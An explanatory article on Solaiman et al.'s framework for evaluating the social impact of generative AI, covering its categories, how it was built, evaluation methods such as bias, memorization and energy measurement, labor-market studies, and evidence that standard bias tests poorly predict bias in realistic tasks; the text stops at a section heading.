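# Solaiman et al.'s framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI

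## What is the framework, and how was it made?

Solaiman et al.'s framework is a guide to evaluating the effects of generative AI on people and society. It covers the kinds of harm that an evaluator should look for, the methods available for each, and the known weaknesses of those methods. It has no fixed set of test questions and produces no score, so it is not a benchmark. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wrote the first version with Zeerak Talat, then at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and 16 coauthors. They posted it online in June 2023.

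By that time, developers of language models were increasingly testing for social harms. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had encouraged this by introducing a section on broader impacts. But the field had not agreed on which harms to test for, or how. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of the paper, points out that companies often relied on tests built in-house. Testing could also be uneven, as when an evaluator examined a multilingual system only in English.

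Most existing guides to evaluation served other purposes. Many were meant for government agencies buying software, such as the impact assessment framework that the research institute AI Now released in 2018. Others were suites of tests for one kind of system, such as Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Meanwhile, governments were drafting rules that mentioned evaluating an AI system's impact, but there was no settled view of what such an evaluation should contain.

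Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, still found no widely accepted taxonomy of social impacts. They adopted Solaiman et al.'s framework because some alternatives were too detailed to apply across many models, some treated social impact as a single item, and some covered only the model's behavior. Solaiman and Talat, who helped create the framework, were advisors on that study, so its choice is not an outside endorsement.

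### The basic terms and the two halves

A generative AI system is a machine-learning system trained to produce content such as text, code, images, audio or video. The kind of content it handles is called its modality. The framework covers five modalities: text (including code), image, video, audio, and combinations of these.

A base system is a generative AI system with no predetermined application. The term covers the model and other components, such as the training data. A language model, for example, is a base system until someone builds it into a tutoring product or a tool for screening job applicants. After that, it has users and people affected by its outputs.

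In this framework, an evaluation is a structured examination that yields evidence about a system or its effects. It can be quantitative, such as measuring an error rate, or qualitative, such as studying moderators' working conditions. A context-free test evaluates a base system without reference to any particular use or users.

The distinction between a base system and a system in use gives the framework its two halves.

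| Half | What evaluators examine | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | The model and its components, with no set use | Bias, stereotypes and representational harms; disparate performance; cultural values and sensitive content; privacy and data protection; environmental costs and carbon emissions; financial costs; data and content moderation labor |
| People and society | What happens when people and institutions use generative AI | Trustworthiness and autonomy; concentration of authority; inequality, marginalization and violence; labor and creativity; ecosystem and environment |

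Representational harm is harm done by portraying a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or by leaving it out. Disparate performance means that a system works better for some groups of people than for others. The labor category in the first half concerns crowdwork, which consists of small paid tasks, such as labeling or moderating data, spread over many remote workers. The second half has a separate labor category for jobs and creative work in the wider economy.

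Solaiman and colleagues designed the two halves to overlap, linking every base-system category to at least one societal category. For example, the carbon emissions from training a model fall under the base-system half, while the uneven spread of environmental damage around the world falls under the societal half.

Solaiman and colleagues use one definition of social impact for both halves of the framework. They define it as a system's effect on people and society, over any length of time, with a focus on "active, measurable, harmful impacts." That focus narrows a very broad definition a good deal, and most of the argument over the framework's scope is about it.

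The authors wrote for three groups. Researchers and developers build the systems and can examine them from the inside. Third-party auditors and red-teamers (who try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) examine systems that others have built. Policymakers address social impact through technical and regulatory means. These groups have different levels of access. For example, an outside auditor can count stereotypes in a model's outputs but may be unable to find out what the developer paid its data labelers.

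All three groups will usually want to do something about the harms they find, but Solaiman and colleagues distinguish evaluating a harm from reducing it. If a language model can reproduce phone numbers from its training data, for example, measuring how often it does so is evaluation. Removing duplicate records from the data, so that the model memorizes less, is mitigation. They treat evaluation as a necessary step before mitigation, and warn that a good evaluation cannot justify using a system in a way that violates people's rights.

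For each base-system category, the authors describe what to evaluate and the limitations of current methods. The half on societal topics is partly a guide to policy, because for each topic it also covers possible remedies, from labeling rules for AI-generated content to retraining for displaced workers.

### How the authors built the list

The list grew out of two workshops that Solaiman and colleagues held with thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. At the first, the experts discussed the possible impacts of systems in each of the five modalities, which produced the underlying scheme for defining and sorting impacts. The organizers then grouped the impacts into broader categories and collected existing evaluation methods for each. The second workshop was about feasibility, specifically which approaches and metrics evaluators had already tried, where these fell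 short, and what might improve them.

The experts started with impacts and then asked about methods, so existing tests alone did not determine the list. Still, the second step favored what evaluators can already do. Solaiman et al. acknowledge that they based the categories and methods on popular evaluations in current use, and that their coverage of methods is not exhaustive.

Both workshops ran under modified Chatham House Rules. The usual rule lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In the modified form, contributors could choose to become named authors, so the author list may differ from the list of attendees.

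The next round was public and took place at ACM FAccT (2023), an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held in Chicago from June 12 to 15, days after the first version of the paper appeared. Solaiman, Talat and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford University and DeepMind ran a session in a track that brings researchers together with people from fields such as journalism, organizing and the arts. In their session description, they said they knew of no definitive resource for evaluating the social impacts of generative AI. They invited participants to add to the framework and to an open-source collection of evaluations, and planned to discuss why developers do or do not carry out such assessments and whether the assessments lead to change.

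Thirty more researchers took part in this session, which focused on existing evaluations for each modality. Thirty researchers then spent one year reviewing the literature for each category, collecting evaluations and sharing their analyses.

A process like this can show that informed people from several sectors think a given impact is worth examining. It can also show, fairly reliably, whether methods for examining it exist, since specialists tend to know the literature in their own area. But agreement among experts is weak evidence that a list is complete, and it provides little information about how common or severe each harm is. Solaiman et al. call their categories non-exhaustive.

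Fourteen contributors worked on the section on bias, two on financial costs, and Solaiman alone on the gap in resources between rich and poor institutions and countries. Headcount is a poor measure of quality, but it indicates where the group's interests lay. Some participants also worked for companies with a stake in how evaluators judge AI.

People who bear the harms are harder to involve. Gohar and Talat (2025), two of the framework's coauthors, summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They report that marginalized communities have too little part in designing and evaluating AI systems, and that the resulting frameworks reflect their needs poorly. They were describing the field in general, but this framework, which began with thirty invited experts, is open to the same criticism.

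Cooper, Berman and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection, to listing impacts at all, in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that evaluating societal impact requires a model of how harm arises from the interaction of AI, people and social structures, and that taxonomies of impact rarely include one. They also argue that societal impacts depend on the application and the setting, and can't be compared on a common scale. They conclude that evaluations based on existing taxonomies are inherently limited, and they would start from governance instead.

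This is partly fair to Solaiman and colleagues, who do sketch some mechanisms. For instance, they explain how automatically removing harmful content can also suppress words that a community has reclaimed. But such passages summarize other people's research topic by topic. They do not give a general account of how a model's properties harm people, and a workshop would be unlikely to produce one.

### Three versions of one paper

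The paper exists in three forms, and the differences have caused some confusion. The 2023 preprint has 18 authors. The 2024 manuscript, which incorporated the conference session and the literature reviews, has 31. The third is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*.

The University of Amsterdam library has a record for each of the two later forms. The first lists Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2024), under the long title, as a 56-page handbook chapter dated June 28, 2024. The second, dated December 18, 2025, is for Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, which drops the last four words of the long title. It also adds a 32nd author, Apostol Vassilev, who had commented on drafts of the 2024 manuscript.

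The category names and definitions here come from the 2024 manuscript. Indirect evidence suggests that the list has not changed since. Talat (2026) presented the same two groups of seven and five categories, with one label shortened to "labor impact," in *Evaluating Generative AI*, a lecture given at the University of Edinburgh on March 3, 2026, after the handbook chapter had come out.

The authors did not retract the paper, although Hugging Face's page for it carries the notice "This paper has been withdrawn" without a reason, and in science that phrase usually suggests a serious flaw. The preprint went up on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, as versions 1 and 2 in June 2023, and the manuscript followed as versions 3 and 4 in June 2024. arXiv later removed versions 3 and 4 because the person who submitted them did not have the right to agree to its license at the time. The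 forthcoming book is probably the reason, since publishers often restrict what authors may license elsewhere. Nobody had found an error, and versions 1 and 2 remain available.

### What the framework leaves out

In the 2023 preprint, the authors stated that existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse, was outside the framework. They removed that statement from the 2024 manuscript, but existential risk remains outside the framework because they still consider only impacts that people have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods.

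The 2024 manuscript has a different exclusion, for harms that arise when a generative system becomes part of a physical one, such as a robot, a self-driving vehicle or a military drone. The framework still covers other military uses, such as an army planning operations with a language model.

Solaiman and colleagues also mention a few tests of whether language models can help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a chemical or biological weapon. They put these tests in the societal half, under concentration of authority, although the tests examine what a model can do. Because Reuel and colleagues used only the seven base-system categories, this placement put such tests outside their scope. They excluded reports from bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered biosecurity and other out-of-scope subjects.

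There is a good case for keeping to documented harms. Evaluators can check whether a test would have caught real instances of a harm, which they can't do if the harm is speculative. Policymakers also need this kind of evidence. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) argue that good policy is extremely hard to make without measuring the technology's material impacts. The limit also keeps attention on people AI already affects.

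Because of this limit, the framework mostly leaves out benefits. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, a review covering work, education and healthcare, describes a technology that could both worsen inequality and ease it. An evaluator using the framework would look mainly for ways it worsens inequality. Solaiman and colleagues briefly acknowledge that automation might increase employment overall, but their list has no category for benefits. This hardly matters to someone looking for harms, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system needs to weigh the benefits too.

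The other drawback is more serious because it affects the search for harm. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) says that generative AI affects society in "often unanticipated ways," but a harm enters the record only after it has happened and someone has written it down. The authors acknowledge that work on bias has favored certain groups and geographies. A list built from the record will tend to inherit those gaps, and the groups that researchers have studied least may have the most undocumented harm.

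Gohar and Talat call the framework a living document and say it is designed so that its list of categories can grow. So far, the additions have been to the methods and literature under each heading. Talat's 2026 lecture included no new category.

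## What can be evaluated in a base system?

The seven base-system categories require two kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to the system can evaluate bias, sensitive content, disparate performance and part of privacy by giving it inputs and studying its outputs. Evaluating environmental costs, financial costs and labor mostly requires facts about how the system was produced, such as how much electricity a training run used, and often only the developer knows them.

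### Bias, stereotypes and representational harms

An evaluator can look for bias in how a system links groups of people with traits, jobs or behavior. Solaiman and colleagues describe intrinsic methods, which test for bias in the model's weights (the numbers it learned during training), and extrinsic methods, which test for bias in its output.

An association test can be intrinsic, meaning it examines the long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar lists. The evaluator measures whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man," then repeats this for many other pairs. The test requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders.

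Extrinsic tests need only the system's outputs. An evaluator might request a hundred short stories about a doctor and count how many of the doctors are men, or change the name in an otherwise identical prompt and compare how positive the replies are. For images, evaluators sometimes run a captioning system over the pictures and analyze the captions. But the captioning system has its own biases, so the results reflect both those and the biases of the system being tested.

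The main limit Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge is that bias depends on context and changes over time, so no fixed test can fully capture it. Most tests use the groups that US and UN guidelines protect, and researchers have studied race and gender the most. Someone evaluating a system built on South Asian data might need to add caste. Many tests also treat groups as separate or binary, so they can miss bias against people who belong to several groups at once. Tests can also produce false positives, such as flagging a factual statement that lactose intolerance is common in some population. The scores also may not predict harm in use.

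### Cultural values and sensitive content

The category "cultural values and sensitive content" covers hate speech, threats, violent or sexual material, and the values that a system's outputs reflect. For example, an evaluator can prompt an image generator about politics and record which countries, parties and buildings appear.

For text, evaluators often use a toxicity classifier, a separate model that scores how hurtful or offensive a passage is likely to seem. They collect thousands of outputs, score them with the classifier and report how many exceed some threshold. Many benchmarks use Google's Perspective API. Comparisons between models are fair only if the evaluator scores them all with the same version of the API.

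Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in abusive comments, so toxicity classifiers may learn to treat them as signs of abuse and give a high score to a neutral sentence like "I am a gay man." They can also mistake a minority dialect for offensive language. Training a model to get low toxicity scores may therefore teach it to avoid mentioning certain groups, which is itself a representational harm.

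Human reviewers are better at judging context, but reading hateful material can seriously harm their mental health. When a system generates images of a real person without consent, Solaiman and colleagues recommend doing the evaluation with that person.

Solaiman et al. concede that there is no standard for what counts as sensitive, because norms differ by culture, region and language. They call the list of topics that make up a cultural viewpoint "infinite," so an evaluator has to choose some of them, and should state whose norms the test reflects.

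### Disparate performance

A system often works worse for groups that appear less in its training data. Solaiman and colleagues cite figures showing that 5% of the world's people speak English at home, while 63.7% of internet communication is in English. They also cite evidence of racial disparities in speech recognition.

To measure this, the evaluator runs the same kind of test for each language, accent or group, holds all of them to the standard of the best-performing one, and reports the results separately. An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a model takes a test with 1,000 questions in two languages:

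| Language | Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Swahili | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |

The overall score is 87%, but the worst-group score, for Swahili, is only 60%. The min-max ratio, which is the lowest group score divided by the highest, is 60/90, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean equal performance. Because Swahili makes up only a tenth of the test, its score has little effect on the overall score. If the Swahili score fell by half, to 30%, the overall score would still be 84%.

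The ratio can also mislead if reported alone. If the English score dropped to 60%, the ratio would rise to 1 without helping any Swahili speaker, so an evaluator should report the group scores as well. The Swahili score is also less precise because it comes from only 100 questions. Its margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±2 for English.

A larger Swahili sample would help, but it may not exist. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of resources that makes systems perform poorly in some languages also leaves those languages with fewer tests.

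### Privacy and data protection

This category covers whether the developer collected its data lawfully and with consent, what it does with users' prompts, and whether the system can reveal personal information. Outsiders can test the last of these directly by checking whether a model has memorized parts of its training data.

In the standard memorization test, the evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

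Much of the recent work on these tests comes from A. Feder Cooper of Yale University and coauthors. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%.

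That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gave each of 50 tokens a 90% chance would produce the whole sequence only about 0.5% of the time. By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. The researchers got it to write out a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from just the first few words. An average over many books would have hidden this, much as the overall score hid the Swahili result.

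More recent studies show that memorization tests can overestimate or underestimate how much a model has memorized. An exact-match test, for example, misses passages that the model reproduces with a few words changed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted these near-copies for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. Including them raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%.

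Evaluators can also make the opposite error and mistake a good guess for memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the same model on endings of only 10 tokens. It reproduced 7.54% of those from Wikipedia text in its training data, but also about 1.84% of those from comparable text it had never seen. So around 24% of the apparent cases of memorization were false. They also tried an existing method in which the evaluator searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. The search found such a prompt for a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model can't have memorized because the remark was made long after its training ended.

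They conclude that claiming memorization requires a matched comparison with unseen text. This doesn't undermine the finding about books. When they made such comparisons for Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token endings, the probability needed to support a claim was at most 10<sup>-21</sup>, far below the earlier threshold of 0.1%.

Outsiders often do not know what was in a closed model's training data, which makes it harder to test for memorization. Memorization is also only part of privacy. A developer can violate privacy by collecting a medical record it had no right to collect, even if the model never reveals it. Solaiman and colleagues therefore say that a thorough privacy evaluation will often require an audit of the developer's processes and governance. They add that the size of training datasets makes scrutiny difficult.

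### Environmental costs and carbon emissions

Evaluators measure the energy a system uses in training and operation, and estimate the resulting carbon emissions. Solaiman and colleagues name tools such as CodeCarbon, which runs alongside a program and estimates its power consumption. They stress that emissions also depend on where the computers are, because some electricity grids are much cleaner than others.

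A useful report includes both the energy used in training and the location of the grid. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, or one million kilowatt-hours (kWh). The run emits 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, but only 50 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh. Readers would miss this eightfold difference if they saw only the energy figure. If they saw only the carbon figure, they couldn't tell whether the developer had trained the model efficiently or just picked a clean grid.

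In practice, evaluators may lack one of these. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of measurement tools, describes one that gives only energy values, so users have to apply the regional carbon figure themselves, which is difficult if they don't know the region. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center."

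Reported emissions also depend on accounting rules. A company can use the emissions of the local grid, or it can subtract the clean energy it has bought. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give both figures for Google's data centers in 2024: 345 grams per kWh by the local method and 94 grams after clean-energy purchases. The same invented training run could therefore be reported as emitting either 345 or 94 tonnes.

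Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the company's Gemini assistant in everyday use and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, idle backup machines, and overhead such as cooling. When the researchers counted only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centers, the electricity estimate fell to 0.10 Wh. The result depends on what is counted, and Solaiman and colleagues had acknowledged that there is no consensus on what to include in an AI system's footprint.

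The Google study is far more detailed than earlier estimates, which relied on guesses about hardware and usage. But it leaves out training, and readers can learn little from a median about the small share of prompts that use a great deal of energy. It also uses internal data that outsiders can't check.

Heatmap News's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported that no AI company had published how the energy use of its models compares. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, introduced CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. Its researchers ran more than 2,400 tests on open models with known hardware. They then matched each closed model to open ones with similar observed performance and used the measurements to estimate its energy use. Sasha Luccioni, who worked on the environmental section of Solaiman et al.'s framework,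 is a member of the company, according to Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026).

By CLEER's estimates, the choice of model can change the energy needed for the same task more than 30-fold. A typical agentic session, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, so a figure for the median chat prompt is a poor guide to the footprint of a company that mainly uses agents. Users of Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* can also change the assumed carbon intensity of the electricity, the variable in the invented example.

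These are still estimates, and they depend partly on what developers disclose. The Gemini estimates start from Google's own figure because outsiders have no accessible tool to measure the energy use of Google's chips. Boris Gamazaychikov, the company's chief executive, told Heatmap News that developers who think the numbers are wrong should "prove it with some actual data."

### Financial costs

The cost of a system is a social impact because it limits who can build, study or use such a system. Evaluators usually estimate it by multiplying the hours of computing by a standard rental price. For instance, 1,000 chips running for 30 days at $2 an hour each would cost $1.44 million. More complete estimates add the costs of data and labor.

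Solaiman and colleagues warn that counting only computing costs leaves out much of the total. Some costs are hidden or indirect, such as the labor of researchers and crowdworkers. Prices also change, so an estimate can go out of date even if the system stays the same. Developers do not routinely publish these figures.

Costs to users are easier to examine. Companies often charge by the token, and the software that splits text into tokens usually produces the fewest for English. If a message takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, the speaker of the other language pays three times as much to send it. The longer version also takes up more of the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The 2024 manuscript cites *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which studies this problem. Outsiders can test this part of the financial category by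 running translations of the same text through the company's token counter and comparing the totals.

### Data and content moderation labor

Crowdworkers collect and label training data, rate a model's answers during development, and moderate its outputs after release. Some spend their days looking at descriptions or images of extreme violence and child abuse. Solaiman and colleagues report that companies have underpaid workers or refused to pay for completed work, and that some companies deliberately employ people with few protections, including refugees and prisoners.

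Evaluators can compare workers' conditions with a published standard, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest two. One is the 18 Criteria for Fairer Microwork, by Berg and colleagues, which cover matters such as whether workers can contest a refusal to pay. The other is the Fairwork Principles from the Oxford Internet Institute, which cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Solaiman and colleagues also recommend that developers use documentation templates such as CrowdWorkSheets to record who the workers were, what instructions they received and how much they earned. These records also help people interpret the model, since the workers' judgments shaped it.

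The main obstacle is missing information. Regulation is weak, companies have reasons to hide their use of cheap labor, and many hire through contractors, which further separates evaluators from the workers. Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can report authoritatively on moderation labor, costs and infrastructure. If a developer discloses nothing about labor, an evaluator should record the conditions as unknown rather than assume there is no problem.

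### Should every category count equally?

Solaiman and colleagues recommend giving all categories equal importance, because an evaluation can provide only limited information about each type of impact. They also want developers to consult everyone with a stake in the system throughout its development, evaluation and deployment.

Dividing an evaluation budget equally among the categories seems unlikely to work, because it would waste money on some and leave too little for others. Asking a developer what it pays its labelers costs almost nothing, though the developer may not answer, while a careful bias study in ten languages could take months. The likely harms also vary by system. A tool for generating realistic images of people needs more work on nonconsensual content than a code-completion model does. Solaiman and colleagues say that evaluators should choose metrics with the deployment context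 in mind and that comparing and selecting evaluations needs further work, but the framework doesn't provide a way to rank them.

The recommendation makes more sense as a rule about what an evaluator may leave out. Toxicity is much easier to score than working conditions, so without such a rule evaluators will tend to favor the convenient categories and neglect the rest. An evaluator with little money could still include all seven categories in the report, saying for each what they tested, what they asked the developer and what remains unknown. They could then spend most of the budget on the harms that seem most likely or most severe for that system and that their access allows them to study.

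## What can be evaluated only in society, and do context-free tests predict it?

In the societal half of the framework, Solaiman and colleagues divide the five categories into twelve subcategories and suggest things to examine in each.

| Category | Subcategory | Example of what to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | Trust in media and information | Public trust, through repeated surveys |
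| | Overreliance on outputs | Whether a model goes along with questions based on false premises |
| | Personal privacy and sense of self | Lost opportunities and damaged reputations |
| Inequality, marginalization and violence | Community erasure | Performance for each group after the developer adds safety filters |
| | Long-term marginalization | Performance for each group in services such as healthcare and finance |
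| | Abusive or violent content | Consent of, and effects on, the people targeted |
| Concentration of authority | Militarization, surveillance and weaponization | Number of systems sold or deployed |
| | Imposing norms and values | Whether a system spreads one culture's norms in other places |
| Labor and creativity | Intellectual property and ownership | Whether training data contains people's original work |
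| | Economy and labor market | Employment, pay and kinds of job |
| Ecosystem and environment | Widening resource gaps | Access to computing power, by sector and region |
| | Environmental impacts | Direct and indirect emissions, and where the damage falls |

Long-term marginalization covers harm from being included in a model's data. A developer that collects data in an Indigenous language without the speakers' consent may improve its model's coverage of the language but still exploit the speakers.

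The methods in this half are less developed than those for base systems, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that it has "limited case studies." Many entries include something to count but no way to link the count to harm. For example, because military and surveillance uses are often secret, Solaiman and colleagues suggest counting devices sold or systems deployed, which they call a "brute force measure." Some research also carries its own risks, since an evaluator may need highly personal information about people to find out whether a system has harmed them.

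### Trust in media and community erasure

To evaluate trust in media, researchers can regularly survey people in several countries about how well they understand generated content and how much they trust it. The repeated surveys show whether trust is changing but not why, since either a disputed election or a large increase in generated articles could lower it.

A fall in trust is also hard to interpret. If many videos are fake, people are sensible to become more suspicious of video, but it is harmful if they start rejecting genuine footage as well. A survey of trust would be more informative if it also tested whether respondents can tell real content from generated content. That test would still require a definition of misleading content, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge there is no universal agreement on what counts as misinformation.

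Some of the remedies Solaiman et al. recommend have side effects that also need evaluating. For trust in media, these include labels on generated content, hidden watermarks and detection software. Users can get around watermarks, and detectors often mistake the writing of non-native speakers for machine output. A school that relies on a detector may therefore accuse honest students of cheating.

Community erasure is often a side effect of developers' efforts to keep harmful text out of training data. They choose their sources, have people or software moderate the content, and block listed keywords. Suppose a keyword list includes a slur that a minority community has reclaimed, and the filter deletes 2% of all text but 20% of that community's posts. The model then has less chance to learn how members of the community write about their own lives, and the developer may miss this loss because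 the model's toxicity scores have improved.

Solaiman and colleagues suggest measuring disparate performance again after the developer adds safety measures. They also suggest examining who the crowdworkers were, since moderators from outside a community may misjudge its speech. Worse performance for one group after filtering is a sign of possible erasure. But an evaluator has to study the group's members themselves to learn whether they then stopped using the system or were disadvantaged because a service relied on it.

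### How privacy connects the two halves

An evaluator can test a model for memorized personal data without knowing anything about the people concerned. Suppose a model reproduces two phone numbers from its training data. One belongs to a plumber who advertises it, and the other to someone hiding from a violent former partner. The test counts each number as one leak, although the first leak is harmless and the second could get someone killed.

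Solaiman and colleagues include lost opportunities and damaged reputations among the societal harms. They say these harms are difficult to enumerate and depend on the type of information, the person's expectations of privacy, and differences in power. Victims may not know what happened. For example, a job applicant rejected because of a leaked medical record will probably never hear the reason.

Privacy also protects autonomy, the ability to run one's own life. Someone might stop asking a chatbot about an illness because they fear the company will share the conversation. A memorization test wouldn't detect this, because the model hasn't leaked anything.

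### Evaluating effects on the labor market

The labor market is one of the easier places to look for societal effects because governments and payroll companies already collect detailed employment records. Solaiman and colleagues suggest tracking unemployment, salaries, and the kinds of job that appear and disappear. Two studies from 2026 are examples of this kind of tracking.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can most readily do or assist with, to less exposed ones. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

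The 19% figure is a shortfall relative to less exposed peers, not a 19% fall in employment. Employment of these young workers fell by about 11% from November 2022, while employment of their less exposed peers grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers originally in exposed jobs, there were now 89. At the peers' rate of growth there would have been 110, so the shortfall is 21 out of 110, or 19%.

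Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Base pay hardly changed, so an evaluator who tracked only wages would have missed the effect. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist workers. A model's effect on jobs therefore depends on how employers use it as well as on what it can do.

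The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

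The Banque de France, the country's central bank, published the French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in October 2026. The study also found that since late 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported the decline as 75,000 fewer such contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contracts were also ending less often, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

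These results are compatible, because a firm that hires fewer people and loses fewer people can keep the same headcount while first jobs become harder to find. The US gap also concerns young workers in particular occupations, whereas the French employment comparison covers firms' entire workforces, where a change among the youngest could easily go undetected.

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, explains that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labor. Researchers can't yet measure the net effect on jobs because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

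One remedy the framework proposes is an automation tax to pay for retraining. Solaiman and colleagues mention that governments could base the tax on how many layoffs automation has caused. If employers are mainly cutting back on hiring, as the US data so far suggest, a tax on layoffs would miss most of automation's effect on jobs.

### Do standard bias tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

The labor-market studies evaluate generative AI as a whole, years after its release. Developers can't use them to judge whether a particular new model will do harm. They rely heavily on tests of the base system for that, so it matters whether those tests predict what happens when people use the system.

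Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Bias in Language Models* for one common bias, the association of occupations with men or women. For the standard test, they gave each model a fragment such as "accountant is" and calculated the probability that the next word would be a male word, such as "his," or a female one. They did this for 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female.

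They summarized the results with three metrics. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the male and female probabilities. Skew keeps the direction of each gap, so it shows an overall lean toward men or women. The stereotype metric is how much the model favors, on average, the gender that holds most of the jobs in each occupation. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a 20% chance of a male word and an 80% chance of a female one, and the reverse for "carpenter." Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.6. Its skew is 0 because the two gaps cancel out, so this heavily stereotyped model would look unbiased if judged by skew alone.

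Lum and colleagues then had the models write longer texts of the kinds people request: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for English learners. They generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and model, and used pronouns to count how many were about men and how many were about women.

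The researchers ran both the standard test and the realistic ones on seven models. For each metric, they compared how the two kinds of test ranked the models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
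| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the standard test was never the least biased on the matching realistic test. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one on the realistic test about one time in seven.

This evidence is limited because the study tested seven models. With a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models also came from only two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, which are now several generations old. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for real-world bias.

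The study also isn't evidence against every test of a base system. Its realistic tasks involved no real users, and the framework's first half already includes similar tests, such as counting the men in generated stories about doctors. An evaluator could respond to the poor correlations by replacing sentence fragments with longer, more natural tasks.

That would be of limited help, because results on one realistic task barely predicted results on another either. Across the nine models tested on these tasks, the average correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. A model that writes gender-balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced English exercises. Lum and colleagues warn that a teacher worried about gender balance would need to test the specific use they plan.

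Bias tests can also fail when someone uses a model's output to make a decision. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, found that common metrics do not reliably capture disparities in who receives a limited resource. For example, a model might score job applicants from two groups that both average 70 points, with one group's scores running from 40 to 100 and the other's from 65 to 75. If the employer interviews only applicants who score above 80, nobody from the second group gets an interview, even though the gap between the groups' averages is zero.

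### Is the problem the test or the missing context?

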